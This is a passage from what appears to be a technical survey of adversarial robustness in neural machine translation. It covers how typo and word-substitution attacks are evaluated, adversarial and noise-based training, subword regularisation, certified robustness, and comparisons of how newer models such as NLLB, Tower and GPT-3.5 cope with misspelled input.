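But a round trip uses two models, and either can make the mistake. In that example the attacked model translated the edited sentence well, and the error came from the model that translated it back. Lai and colleagues therefore add a second round trip, which starts from the translation. They count an adversarial example only if the first trip goes badly and the second goes reasonably well:

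$$d_{src} = \frac{\text{sim}(x, g(f(x))) - \text{sim}(\hat{x}, g(f(\hat{x})))}{\text{sim}(x, g(f(x)))} > \beta$$

$$d'_{tgt} = \frac{\text{sim}(y, f(g(y))) - \text{sim}(\hat{y}_M, f(g(\hat{y}_M)))}{\text{sim}(y, f(g(y)))} < \gamma$$

Here $f$ is the attacked model, $g$ translates in the other direction, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are thresholds. Both thresholds are 0.5 for English-German and English-French. For Chinese-English, $\beta$ is 0.01 and $\gamma$ is 0.5.

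This method suits word replacements better than typos. If a system translates *C'étiat en Jiullet 1969* correctly, translating the result back should give *C'était en Juillet 1969*. The corrected spelling lowers the system's score because it differs from the misspelled source. A system that copies misspelled words without translating them could get them back unchanged and appear to have done well. For spelling errors, the original reference is usually the fairer standard if readers can still work out the original sentence.

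### Language models as judges

A language model can compare meanings directly, which should help with synonyms. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) describes an attack on reasoning models that used a language model to check whether each edited question still meant the same thing. People checked 50 edited questions from each of three datasets and found that 98%, 94% and 88% kept their meaning. These results are encouraging, but with samples of 50, the true figure for the last dataset could be from about 76% to 94%. The attack replaced tokens in English questions, so the results don't show how well a language model can judge misspelled words in other languages.

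Telling a model failure from a changed source sentence may be difficult. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, presents a collection of 68 text edits for testing language models and uses Llama-3.3-70B to judge whether they preserve meaning. The judge found the same meaning in every case for formatting changes, in 74% of cases for word-level noise such as typos, dropped words and synonyms, and in only 15% for a control group of edits that changed the content. So the judge could generally tell harmless edits from harmful ones.

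The judge gave low ratings to character edits, such as replacing letters with look-alikes or digits, even though the text remains legible. Tran expected this because these edits are meant to change the surface form heavily. The judge may also give low ratings because it processes text as subword units. Unusual spellings could then cause errors in the judge just as they do in the translation model, and an evaluation would discard the examples that expose the weakness.

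Tran also measured edit distance, the number of character changes relative to the text's length. A judge's approval means little if the text has hardly changed. Edit distance correlated only weakly with the judge's verdict (−0.37), so it adds information. The similarity of the two texts' vectors correlated more strongly (0.57), so it adds less.

Researchers who attack commercial translators still mostly use automatic scores for both the source and the translation. On Google's English-French service, the sum of source similarity and relative chrF loss is 1.15 for the five-query attack by Wang and colleagues and 0.88 for PROTES. The source similarity comes from sentence vectors instead of chrF, so a sum of 1 is no longer an exact dividing line.

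### When the author meant it

The criterion treats a corrected translation as the right answer. Parthasarathi, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *Sometimes We Want Translationese*, object that unusual input is not always a mistake. A language learner may want a translation that shows their errors, a poet may have chosen an odd word order, and "the man bit the dog" is unlikely but clear. A system that changes it to "the dog bit the man" is robust but unfaithful to the author.

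They measured the two properties separately by changing the word order of English sentences in 16 ways:

$$\text{robustness} = \text{sim}(y, f(\hat{x})), \qquad \text{faithfulness} = \text{sim}(\hat{y}, f(\hat{x}))$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the reference with its words rearranged in the same way. They tested OPUS models, a widely used family of Transformers, with seven target languages. Robustness was generally higher than faithfulness in all of them.

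In one of the researchers' examples, a program moved the verbs around in the Bible verse "Don't be overcome by evil, but overcome evil with good", so that it ended "but be evil with good". The Japanese translation of the altered verse matched the reference exactly, while the translation of the correct verse scored only 0.42. The model may have memorised the verse. The researchers chose this example because the altered version scored higher, which rarely happened, but it shows how completely a model can ignore the source's meaning.

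The average results are harder to interpret. No user would want a German sentence with all its words in reverse order, so low faithfulness to such a reference is not a fault. Swapping two nouns is a better test because the new sentence often has a clear meaning. Misspellings add another problem, since it is unclear which misspelling of "nevertheless" would be the faithful translation of *Trozdem*. But low faithfulness is still a concern when a spelling could be deliberate. A system that translates *zieht* ("pulls") as if it were *sieht* ("sees") will correct some typos but mistranslate some sentences where *zieht* was intended.

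Human translators have no single rule for such cases either. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025) compared the translation instructions for four collections of social media posts. All four called for correcting ordinary spelling and grammar errors, but they differed on deliberate features such as stretched words, capital letters, slang and repeated punctuation. For a word like *ouiii* ("yesss"), translators were told to use the standard form in one collection and an equivalent in the target language in the other three.

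A translation can therefore lose points for following a different convention. When Nishimwe and colleagues gave the language model Gemma-2-9B the instructions for the least standardised collections, its scores on the most standardised one fell. Scores from COMET-Kiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference, varied less with style but were still lowest for very informal translations in most of the collections. Nishimwe and colleagues recommend using several references in different styles when style is unimportant, and suggest giving the same explicit instructions to the translation system and to a language model that evaluates its output when style matters.

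Other translations are wrong under any convention. A French post began *Thomas stoplé qitte nabila*, where *stoplé* is a phonetic spelling of *s'il te plaît* ("please"). Gemma-2-9B wrote "Thomas stopped, quit Nabila", with or without the instructions. A French reader would recognise the plea, so this is a failure of the model.

### What to report

The results of an attack are much easier to interpret when researchers report:

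- The edit budget and the rules for choosing edits. One synonym attack had seemed better than another, but when Morris and colleagues gave both the same limits, the order reversed. The apparent winner had simply been free to change more.
- The share of words altered. Two edits are minor in a paragraph and may affect half of a four-word sentence. A budget in characters also doesn't show whether the edits fell on one word or on many.
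- Source similarity, with human checks on a sample. It should cover the successful attacks separately. In *TransFool* (2023), the examples with which two older attacks cut BLEU by more than half were neither fluent nor close to the original in meaning, so they were not valid.
- Damage to the translation, relative to its clean score and alongside the source similarity. A sum of 1.06 could mean a similarity of 0.88 with damage of 0.18, or 0.60 with 0.46. The second attack has rewritten much of the sentence.
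- A random baseline with the same kinds and number of edits. Michel and colleagues did not compare CharSwap with random swaps, so their results don't show how much the gradients contributed.

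## Training on perturbed text

The most direct defence against misspellings is adversarial training. A program takes a source sentence $x$ with its correct translation $y$, perturbs $x$ to get $\hat{x}$, and adjusts the model's parameters to make $y$ more probable when the input is $\hat{x}$.

Learning only from damaged text could make a model worse at translating clean text, so many versions use both. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* gives the mixed loss as

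$$L'(x, y) = (1 - \alpha)\,\text{NLL}(x, y) + \alpha\,\text{NLL}(\hat{x}, y)$$

NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is another name for the log-loss $J$, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the perturbed sentence. In the two-word example near the start, a typo raised the loss from 0.92 to 3.22, so the mixed loss with $\alpha = 0.5$ is 2.07. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 trains only on the perturbed sentence.

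Searching for the most damaging edits to every sentence at every training step would be ideal but far too slow, so researchers use random edits or a quick gradient search. They also differ in how often they generate new edits and how much clean text they keep, which probably explains some of their conflicting results.

### One fixed copy of the noise

Belinkov and Bisk made one noisy copy of the training text for each kind of noise and trained a new charCNN model on each copy. The noisy copy replaced the clean text, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1$. For mixtures, they chose one kind of noise at random for each sentence. These are the French BLEU scores:

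| Training text | Clean | Swap | Middle Random | Fully Random | Keyboard Typo | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.54 | 10.52 | 9.71 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Swap | 39.01 | 42.56 | 33.64 | 2.72 | 4.85 | 16.43 |
| Fully Random | 39.53 | 39.46 | 39.13 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Keyboard Typo | 38.49 | 10.56 | 8.69 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Natural | 28.77 | 12.45 | 8.39 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
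| Fully Random, Keyboard Typo and Natural mixed | 36.97 | 36.92 | 36.65 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

Training on one kind of noise removes nearly all the damage from that kind. For example, the score on keyboard typos rises from 8.26 to 38.88. But the benefit hardly extends to other kinds. A model trained on keyboard typos translates text with swapped letters no better than one trained on clean text.

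Scrambling is a partial exception, because training on fully shuffled words also prepares a model for milder shuffles and swaps. Training on swaps does not prepare a model for fully shuffled words, on which it scores 2.72. Training on fully shuffled words also lowers the score on keyboard typos from 8.26 to 3.11.

The model trained on the mixture scores above 31 on every test, but it loses 5.6 BLEU on clean French text. The losses on clean German and Czech are 3.5 and 4.7. It also translates the scrambled "Cambridge" sentence recognisably, though with a strange clause about "which technology in a word is going to get the letters".

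The same mixture did not help meanChar, the encoder that ignores letter order. After training on it, the French meanChar model scored about 3 BLEU on each of scrambled words, keyboard typos and natural errors. Noisy training text is therefore not enough, and the encoder must also be able to represent the different kinds of error.

### What the filters learned

It is surprising that charCNN can learn to translate scrambled words, since its filters respond to letters in a particular order. Belinkov and Bisk suggested that some filters learn to ignore the order. If a filter has the same weights $w$ at all six positions in its window, its response depends only on the sum of the character vectors:

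$$\tanh\left(w \cdot (c_i + c_{i+1} + \dots + c_{i+5}) + b\right)$$

Rearranging the letters inside the window leaves this sum unchanged. In longer words, scrambling can still move letters from one window to another.

To test the idea, Belinkov and Bisk measured how much each filter's weights vary across the six positions. Each of the 25 numbers in a character's vector has six weights per filter, one for each position. If all six are 0.3, their variance is 0, and if they alternate between 0.3 and −0.3, it is 0.09. They averaged these variances over the 1,000 filters, which gave 25 averages per model.

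The averages were by far the lowest in the models trained on fully shuffled words, high in those trained on keyboard typos or natural errors, and in between in those trained on the mixture. So the models trained on shuffled words had learned something close to meanChar. This explains why keyboard typos harm them so much, since meanChar has the same weakness.

The analysis is less informative about the mixture. Belinkov and Bisk suspected that different filters specialise in different kinds of noise, but an average over 1,000 filters is not enough to confirm this. The average could be the same whether half of the filters had nearly equal weights and the other half very unequal ones, or all of them had moderately unequal weights. The variances also depend on the overall size of the weights, so a model with smaller weights would have lower variances even if its filters were just as sensitive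 to order.

### Learning a list of natural errors

Training on natural errors raises the French score on natural errors from 17.42 to 36.00. However, the training and test errors come from the same list, which has only two or three misspellings per word on average. A common word occurs thousands of times in the training text, so the model probably encounters all of that word's listed misspellings. It can learn *Trozdem* as an alternative spelling of *Trotzdem* without getting better at translating misspellings that are not on the list.

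Belinkov and Bisk checked that this overlap did not reduce the share of test words that were missing from the training text. The share was about the same with natural errors as with clean text, and every type of synthetic noise increased it. But the similar share also means that the natural-error test contained few unfamiliar strings for a model trained on natural errors. To measure how well the training generalises, researchers would have to keep some of the misspellings out of the training text.

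The model's score on clean text is some indirect evidence that it recognised many correct spellings from their misspelled versions. The program replaced every listed word in the training text with an error, so the correct spellings of these words should rarely have appeared there. They make up 41% of the words in the clean French test. If the model had failed on all of them, the rough formula used earlier would predict about 11 BLEU, but it scored 28.77.

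### Edits chosen with gradients

Ebrahimi and colleagues used their one-shot search, which applies one edit to each word, to make new training examples for every batch of sentences. Because the examples are remade for each batch, they repeatedly target the model's current weaknesses. The team trained on both the clean and the edited sentences because leaving out the clean ones lowered the score on clean text too much.

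The procedure takes about three times as long as ordinary training. This is consistent with its three passes through the network: one to choose the edits, one to learn from the clean sentences and one to learn from the edited ones.

They compared five ways of training French charCNN models:

- Vanilla uses only clean text.
- FIDS-B uses random flips, insertions, deletions and swaps.
- FIDS-W uses the same four edits, chosen with gradients.
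- Rand+Key+Nat is Belinkov and Bisk's mixture of shuffled words, keyboard typos and natural errors.
- Ensemble takes half of its perturbed examples from the gradient search and half from shuffled words and natural errors.

The table gives BLEU on clean text, on text with edits chosen with gradients or at random, and on three of the earlier kinds of noise:

| Training | Clean | Gradient edits | Random edits | Natural | Keyboard Typo | Fully Random | Average |
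|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 37.54 | 5.36 | 6.85 | 19.17 | 12.12 | 4.75 | 14.30 |
| FIDS-B | 34.48 | 13.60 | 32.62 | 21.59 | 28.48 | 6.82 | 22.92 |
| FIDS-W | 37.15 | 31.94 | 32.72 | 23.65 | 31.18 | 7.78 | 27.40 |
| Rand+Key+Nat | 34.55 | 7.08 | 12.05 | 30.74 | 32.82 | 34.01 | 25.20 |
| Ensemble | 37.81 | 30.01 | 32.00 | 30.27 | 29.36 | 34.42 | 32.30 |

The paper gives Vanilla's average as 15.95, but its six scores average 14.30. The correction makes the gains from training slightly larger.

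FIDS-W raises the score under gradient edits from 5.36 to 31.94 and loses only 0.4 BLEU on clean text. It also translates keyboard typos well, because these typos are flips. But it scores only 7.78 on fully shuffled words, which differ from the original by far more than one edit. Ensemble trains partly on shuffled words and scores 34.42 on them. It has the best average and translates clean text as well as Vanilla does, although its score on natural errors again benefits from the shared list.

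The comparison with FIDS-B and Rand+Key+Nat overstates the advantage of gradients. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked Vanilla, FIDS-W and Ensemble on clean test sentences, but they attacked the other models on sentences that already contained the kind of noise used in their training. The scores of 13.60 and 7.08 therefore reflect both the noise and the attack. FIDS-B also follows Belinkov and Bisk's training approach, so a lack of clean training sentences may explain some of its lower score on clean text.

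A more serious limit is that the test used the same one-shot attack as the training. An attacker could recompute the gradients after every edit, use a beam search or make several edits in one word. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not report how well the trained models withstand these attacks, or attempts to remove or replace a chosen word.

A model can also resist a gradient attack because its gradients no longer predict well which edits are harmful. This cannot fully explain FIDS-W's resistance, because its score on random edits also improves, from 6.85 to 32.72. But gradient edits now lower its score only slightly more than random ones do. Either few edits are still much more harmful than average, or the one-shot search no longer finds them. Only a stronger search could distinguish between these possibilities.

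### Whether synthetic noise helps with natural errors

Belinkov and Bisk concluded that synthetic noise does not prepare a model for natural errors. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019). They trained a Transformer with a charCNN encoder on the same TED collection. Each word had a 10% chance of receiving each of the four character edits, which left about 60% of the words clean. On text with as many natural errors as their list allowed, the German-English score rose from 12.49 to 23.34 BLEU, while the score on clean text fell by only 0.67.

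An obvious explanation is that Belinkov and Bisk's synthetic noise contained no deletions or insertions, although omitted letters made up about a third of the German errors they examined by hand. Karpukhin and colleagues tested the contribution of each edit on German natural errors:

| Edit | BLEU with only this edit in training | BLEU with the other three edits |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 17.39 | 14.96 |
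| Insert | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Flip | 11.99 | 20.23 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

The score is 12.49 without any noise in training and 23.34 with all four edits. Deletions are clearly the most useful. The results for single edits are hard to compare with those for the full mixture, because single edits affect only 10% of the words instead of 40%. Removing one edit at a time is a better test, since most of the noise remains. Removing deletions loses more than three quarters of the gain, while removing swaps makes almost no difference. The small effect of removing swaps fits Ebrahimi and colleagues' finding that a single swap is the rarest of the four edits among natural errors in all three languages.

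If the missing edits were the whole explanation, adding them to a model like Belinkov and Bisk's should produce a similar improvement. Ebrahimi and colleagues' FIDS models provide this test, because they use charCNN with recurrent networks and include deletions and insertions. The table shows how much each kind of synthetic training changed BLEU on natural errors:

| Synthetic noise in training | French | German | Czech |
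|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffles and keyboard typos (Belinkov and Bisk) | +1.29 | +1.57 | −1.48 |
| Four edits, random (FIDS-B) | +2.42 | +2.98 | +0.60 |
| Four edits, chosen with gradients (FIDS-W) | +4.48 | +4.48 | +2.02 |
| Four edits in 40% of words (Karpukhin and colleagues) | +7.95 | +10.85 | +2.27 |

Adding the missing edits helps but explains only part of the difference, since FIDS-B gains less than a third as much as the Transformer in every language. Karpukhin and colleagues also added new noise on every pass through the training text and left most words intact, which may have taught the model to use neighbouring words to interpret a misspelled one. The Transformer architecture may have helped too. No experiment changed these factors one at a time. The test sets also contain different amounts of noise, so the gains are only roughly comparable.

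Training on synthetic noise can improve the translation of natural misspellings, but the largest gains occur on text with far more errors than most people make. In German, it raised BLEU by 3.39 when natural errors affected 9.7% of words, but by only 0.22 at the lightest level, 2.4%. At the lightest level, BLEU rose by 1.15 for French and fell by 0.12 for Czech.

Training on perturbed text made no clear difference on posts from the discussion site Reddit. The English-to-French score fell from 21.1 to 20.6 BLEU, and the French-to-English score rose from 23.6 to 24.1. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that spelling errors are not especially common in these posts. Much of the difficulty comes from new words, slang, emoticons and deliberate abbreviations, such as *catho* for *catholique*. Random edits to single letters would rarely produce such a form.

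### Edits that keep the meaning

Adversarial training assumes that $y$ is still a correct translation of $\hat{x}$. If an edit turns "friendly" into "hostile", the training pair teaches the model to translate "hostile" as if it meant "friendly". To measure the harm from such pairs, Michel and colleagues trained word-based recurrent models with their unconstrained attack and with CharSwap, which swaps neighbouring letters. They changed three words per sentence and chose all three at once, which kept training time under twice the usual.

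The table shows French-English results with $\alpha = 1$. Damage is the relative loss in chrF under a CharSwap attack, multiplied by 100:

| Training | Clean chrF | Damage under CharSwap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.67 | 23.60 |
| Unconstrained attack | 53.39 | 25.67 |
| CharSwap | 55.60 | 15.72 |

Training on CharSwap examples reduces the damage from CharSwap attacks by a third, with almost no loss of translation quality on clean text. Training on unconstrained word replacements makes the model worse both under attack and on clean text. Adding clean sentences to the word-replacement training ($\alpha = 0.5$) recovers most of the lost quality on clean text but still gives no protection against CharSwap.

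These models, however, had a fixed list of words, and CharSwap keeps altering a word until it is no longer on the list, so every altered word reaches the encoder as the same "unknown" marker. This training can teach the model to guess a missing word from its neighbours, but not to read the letters of a misspelled one. The results are good evidence that meaning matters when choosing training examples, but they give little indication of how much CharSwap would help a model that reads characters.

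### Varying the subword units

The main problem for BPE models is that a typo splits a word into unfamiliar fragments. *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) addresses this without misspelling any of the training text. At each merge step during training, it skips each available merge with some probability, usually 10%, so the same word appears split in different ways.

In the toy dictionary used earlier, *lower* consists of *low* and *er*. With BPE-dropout, it might appear as *lo*, *w* and *er*, or as *l*, *o*, *w* and *er*. The model learns that these pieces can also mean "lower", which should help when a typo produces similar fragments. After training, translation uses ordinary BPE, so the method does not noticeably slow the system down.

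Provilkov and colleagues tested it by deleting, inserting or replacing one character in about 10% of the source words:

| Languages and training pairs | Clean, BPE | Clean, dropout | Misspelled, BPE | Misspelled, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-German, 4.5 million | 27.41 | 28.01 | 24.45 | 26.03 |
| German-English, 4.5 million | 32.69 | 34.19 | 29.71 | 32.03 |
| English-French, 4 million | 33.38 | 33.85 | 30.30 | 32.13 |
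| English-French, 16 million | 34.37 | 34.82 | 31.23 | 32.94 |

Scores on misspelled text rise by 1.6 to 2.3 BLEU, partly because translation improves in general. The drop in score from clean to misspelled text shrinks by 28% to 44%. This is a useful gain for a method that needs no examples of misspellings, and it holds even with 16 million training pairs.

BPE-dropout may work because it makes the learned vectors reflect spelling better, although they still contain no explicit record of it. With BPE-dropout, units with similar vectors more often share sequences of letters. Provilkov and colleagues measured the share of four-letter sequences in a unit's ten nearest neighbours that also occur in the unit itself, and found that it was 0.29 with BPE-dropout and 0.18 without.

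Much of the damage remains even after training on perturbed text. In two tests in *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation* (2020), models trained with BPE-dropout kept 84% and 90% of their scores on clean text when the source contained misspellings.

Park, Sung and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Subword Regularization for Robust Neural Machine Translation*, chose the pieces with gradients instead of at random. They represent each possible way of splitting a word by the average of its units' vectors, then use the HotFlip estimate to find the split that should raise the loss most:

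$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{s} \; g \cdot \left(e(s) - e(\tilde{s})\right)$$

Here $\tilde{s}$ is the normal split, $s$ is an alternative, $e$ is the average vector and $g$ is the average gradient. The letters stay the same, so the sentence's meaning cannot change.

They compared this with ordinary training and with an earlier form of subword regularisation, which samples splits that a small language model considers likely. These are French-English BLEU scores when each word has a given chance of containing a typo:

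| Training | Clean | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.9 | 30.7 | 20.3 | 11.4 |
| Sampled splits | 38.1 | 33.2 | 23.3 | 14.7 |
| Splits chosen with gradients | 38.5 | 34.8 | 28.7 | 21.8 |

At the highest typo rate, choosing splits with gradients nearly doubles the score. One French example misspells *fenêtres* (windows) in *petites fenêpres* and *taille* (size) in *une taile déshumanisante*. The ordinary model translated this as "Small chicks, a dehumanizing carve". With sampled splits, the translation was "Small fentress, a dehumanizing tail", and with splits chosen by gradients it was the correct "Small windows, a dehumanizing size".

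On Reddit posts, where random misspellings had brought no clear benefit, Park and colleagues' method also scored 1.3 to 2.6 BLEU higher than ordinary training. Learning to combine unfamiliar pieces may help with slang and new words as well as typos. But the method also raised the score on clean Czech-English text from 28.9 to 32.1, so the gains on Reddit posts may partly reflect a better model overall.

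Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to language models in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*. They found that splitting the input into tokens in random ways lowered the accuracy of an ordinarily trained Llama model with about a billion parameters by 29.8%, even though the text was unchanged. Training or fine-tuning on random splits made models more robust to both random and adversarial changes, without lowering accuracy or slowing them down in use. The study did not focus on translation.

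### When the translation is the noisy part

Noise in the source sentence can be useful because the correct translation shows the model what the writer meant. Errors in the translation have no such benefit. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, added different kinds of bad data to the training text of a German-English system that scored 27.2 BLEU:

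| Added data | Score with 5% added | Score with 100% added |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences paired with the wrong translation | 26.5 | 25.3 |
| Source sentences with their words shuffled | 26.9 | 25.5 |
| German sentences paired with copies of themselves | 17.6 | 3.2 |

The percentages are relative to the amount of clean data. Wrong pairings do only moderate harm, probably because they are random and don't teach the model a consistent alternative. Untranslated copies are far worse because copying is an easy rule for a model to learn. When the training data included untranslated copies equal to 20% of the clean data, 60% of the system's output sentences were exact copies of the German.

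A sample of 200 sentence pairs from a large web collection contained 41% wrong pairings and 4% untranslated sentences. Khayrallah and Koehn found that adding an equal amount of this collection to clean training data lowered a neural system's score from 27.2 to 17.3, while an older statistical system, which translated phrase by phrase, improved slightly. Filtering out untranslated pairs is therefore a separate task from training on misspellings, and a more urgent one for anyone using web text.

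*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) found a similar difference in language models fine-tuned to translate from English into French. With 40% noise, replacing reference translations with unrelated sentences lowered Llama-2's score from 51.95 to 50.37 BLEU, while adding typos to the source gave 52.04. The much smaller GPT-2 scored 5.08 with clean data, 1.84 with unrelated references and 4.79 with typos. These scores measure the effect of noisy training data, not how well the models translate misspelled text.

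### Fine-tuning larger translation models

Training a large model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so recent work usually adds noise when fine-tuning an existing one. In *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025) put one wrong article, preposition or noun number into each sentence where possible, then fine-tuned only the encoders of OPUS-MT, M2M100, mBART and NLLB on the result. They also fine-tuned a second copy of each model on the clean versions of the same sentences, to separate the effect of the errors from that of further training on the same subject matter.

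When M2M100 translated from English into Spanish, a wrong preposition lowered the COMET score by 1.36 points. The drop was still 1.0 after fine-tuning on clean text, but 0.28 after fine-tuning on text with errors. For NLLB, the drop caused by wrong articles fell from 0.74 to 0.01. Fine-tuning on text with errors did not lower scores on clean text, and in some cases they were slightly higher than after fine-tuning on clean text.

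Issam and colleagues also examined how the encoder handles an error. They used a simple classifier to detect the wrong word from each layer's vectors, and its accuracy rose through roughly the first half of the layers. Across all the layers, the word's vector moved closer to that of the correct form. Certain attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that combine information from different words, contributed most to this correction, and models fine-tuned on errors relied on these heads more.

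The errors in this study were real words in the wrong grammatical form, which do not break into unfamiliar fragments as typos do. The results show that a little targeted training can make large translation models more robust, but the same amount may not be enough for misspellings. More training on clean text is unlikely to be a substitute for targeted training. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open language models and found that training them to follow instructions improved their scores on clean text but could make them less robust to typos.

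Character noise can also prepare a model for dialects, whose spellings often differ by a few letters from the standard language. According to *Add Noise, Tasks, or Layers?* (2025), several studies found that such noise helps models transfer to closely related languages and dialects. *DialUp!* (2025) builds on this approach to adapt a pretrained translation model to dialects for which it has no training data.

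### Guarantees

All of these results come from tests with particular attacks, so they can't rule out a more harmful edit that nobody tried. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no set of up to $r$ edits can change a model's output for a given input. Such certificates exist for classifiers.

*RS-Del* (2023) obtains them by random deletion. It makes many copies of the input, deletes each symbol with probability $p$, and lets the classifier vote on the copies. Suppose an attacker replaces $r$ symbols. With probability $p^r$, the deletions remove all of them, and the edited text is then indistinguishable from the original. The edits can therefore change at most a share $1 - p^r$ of the votes. If the correct class originally had a share $\mu$, its new share is at least

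$$\mu - 1 + p^r$$

The same bound covers insertions and deletions. If $p = 0.9$ and 95% of the votes are correct, the correct class keeps at least 54% of the votes after any five edits, so five edits can't change the result. After six edits the bound falls to 48%, and the guarantee no longer holds. The program estimates $\mu$ from a sample of copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

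*CERT-ED* (2024) extends this method to text classification with several classes. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, instead train a classifier whose scores can change only by a limited amount with each character edit, so they can compute a certificate in a single forward pass. When classifying news articles by topic, they could guarantee a correct label for 38.80% of articles after any one edit, but for only 13.93% after any two.

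*Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) describes a certificate for language models that covers only word replacements. This kind of certificate does not allow for changes in the number of units in the input, which a character edit can cause.

No comparable guarantee appears to exist for translation. Voting works for a classifier because it assigns each of the thousands of copies one of a handful of labels, whereas a translation system may produce a different sentence for almost every copy. Deleting nine tenths of the characters would also leave too little text to translate, though it may leave enough to recognise a topic.

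In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) suggest a possible way around the first problem. They use a separate classifier, called an oracle, to sort a model's free-form answers into categories, and then derive a guarantee for the category. They studied models that answer questions about images. For translation, the oracle would have to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, and the guarantee would hold only if the oracle's error rate had a known limit.

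## How robust newer translation models are, and whether spelling correction still helps

Many of the large translation models that came after 2020 handle typos far better than the small models that researchers attacked in 2018, even without special training. Peters and Martins compared four systems:

- OPUS is a family of small Transformers with 74 to 235 million parameters. Each model translates in one direction between two languages.
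- NLLB is a translation model for 202 languages, tested here in the version with 3.3 billion parameters.
- Tower is a language model with 7 billion parameters, derived from Llama 2 and trained to follow translation instructions in 10 languages.
- GPT-3.5 is a language model from OpenAI, which has not published its architecture or training data. The version in the test dates from November 2023 and is long superseded.

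### Measuring the loss from typos

The source text came from FLORES-200, a standard set of test sentences with translations in about 200 languages. A program added one of four kinds of typo to 10% of the words, then to larger shares, up to every word. It swapped two neighbouring letters, left out a letter, doubled a letter, or replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key on that language's keyboard.

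Peters and Martins scored the translations with COMET, on a scale where 100 is best. They gave COMET the clean source sentence instead of the misspelled one.

To describe each system's decline with one number, they fitted a straight line to the losses. If $p_k$ is the share of altered words at noise level $k$ and $d_k$ is the change in COMET from the clean score, the slope of the line is

$$b = \frac{\sum_k p_k \, d_k}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

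This is the COMET-slope, which estimates how the score would change if every word contained a typo. A value near 0 means that a system is robust. The line has to pass through zero because text without typos causes no loss.

Suppose a system loses 2 points when 10% of the words have typos, 12 points at 50% and 30 points at 100%. Its COMET-slope is $-36.2/1.26 \approx -28.7$, close to the 30-point loss at 100%. With ten evenly spaced noise levels, those from 60% upwards carry 86% of the weight, so the COMET-slope is a better guide to performance on badly damaged text than on text with few typos.

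These are the results for English-to-German translation:

| System | Clean COMET | Slope, swapped letters | Slope, missing letter | Slope, repeated letter | Slope, neighbouring key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 84.61 | −73.61 | −69.40 | −56.35 | −74.13 |
| NLLB | 87.82 | −22.45 | −22.13 | −3.73 | −26.20 |
| Tower | 88.21 | −19.42 | −18.42 | −3.21 | −28.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.52 | −3.89 | −6.59 | −1.14 | −8.19 |

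The models' scores on clean text are within four points of one another, but OPUS's score drops about 19 times as much as GPT-3.5's when letters are swapped. Testing only on clean text would therefore have revealed almost none of this difference in robustness.

Keyboard typos do the most damage to all four systems in this language pair, as they did to some of the older models. Repeated letters barely affect the three larger systems but lower OPUS's score by more than half.

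GPT-3.5's robustness to typos did not extend to every script. A Korean syllable is a block of two or more letters, each with its own key, so the program broke the blocks into single letters before adding typos. The syllable 한 (*han*) consists of ㅎ, ㅏ and ㄴ, and if a typist swaps the first two, the letters no longer form a block. When GPT-3.5 translates from Korean into English, its slope for swaps is −20.89, compared with −3.76 to −6.78 for all the other language pairs. That is hardly better than NLLB's −22.89, though OPUS is still the most fragile at −50.02.

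### Why some models are more robust

The three stronger systems are all much larger than OPUS and all cover many languages, so either property could explain their robustness. To check this, Peters and Martins repeated the English-French swap test with three more models: the 1.2-billion-parameter version of M2M, an older multilingual translation model, and two smaller versions of NLLB.

M2M lost nearly as much as OPUS. The NLLB model with 1.3 billion parameters, which is multilingual like M2M and about the same size, declined along much the same curve as the version with 3.3 billion. So neither size nor the number of languages is enough to make a model robust. Size may still contribute, since the smallest NLLB model, with 600 million parameters, fell between OPUS and the larger NLLB models. But that model is a compressed copy of one with 54 billion parameters, so some of its robustness may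 come from that larger model.

Subword splitting is another possible cause, because a typo can break a familiar unit into unfamiliar fragments. The table gives the average number of units per word, before and after a keyboard typo in every word:

| System | English, clean | English, typos | Korean, clean | Korean, typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 1.25 | 2.71 | 1.75 | 2.93 |
| NLLB | 1.40 | 2.20 | 2.03 | 3.02 |
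| Tower | 1.42 | 2.47 | 6.37 | 7.44 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.24 | 2.23 | 4.17 | 5.12 |

When text is misspelled, the number of units per English word more than doubles for OPUS and rises by 57% to 80% for the other systems. These increases only roughly match the systems' ranking by robustness. GPT-3.5 starts with as few units per word as OPUS, and its count rises more steeply than NLLB's, yet it loses far less translation quality than either. The extra units also slow every system down, even when the typos are missing letters, which shorten the text.

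Korean is a better test because Tower and GPT-3.5 already split clean Korean into very small pieces, and a typo leaves most of them unchanged. Peters and Martins measured the overlap between the units of the clean and the misspelled text on a scale from 0 to 100. With swapped letters in every word, the overlap was 50.0 for Tower and 27.6 for NLLB. Tower's slope was still slightly worse than NLLB's (−26.16 against −22.89), although Tower should have been clearly more robust if this overlap determined robustness.

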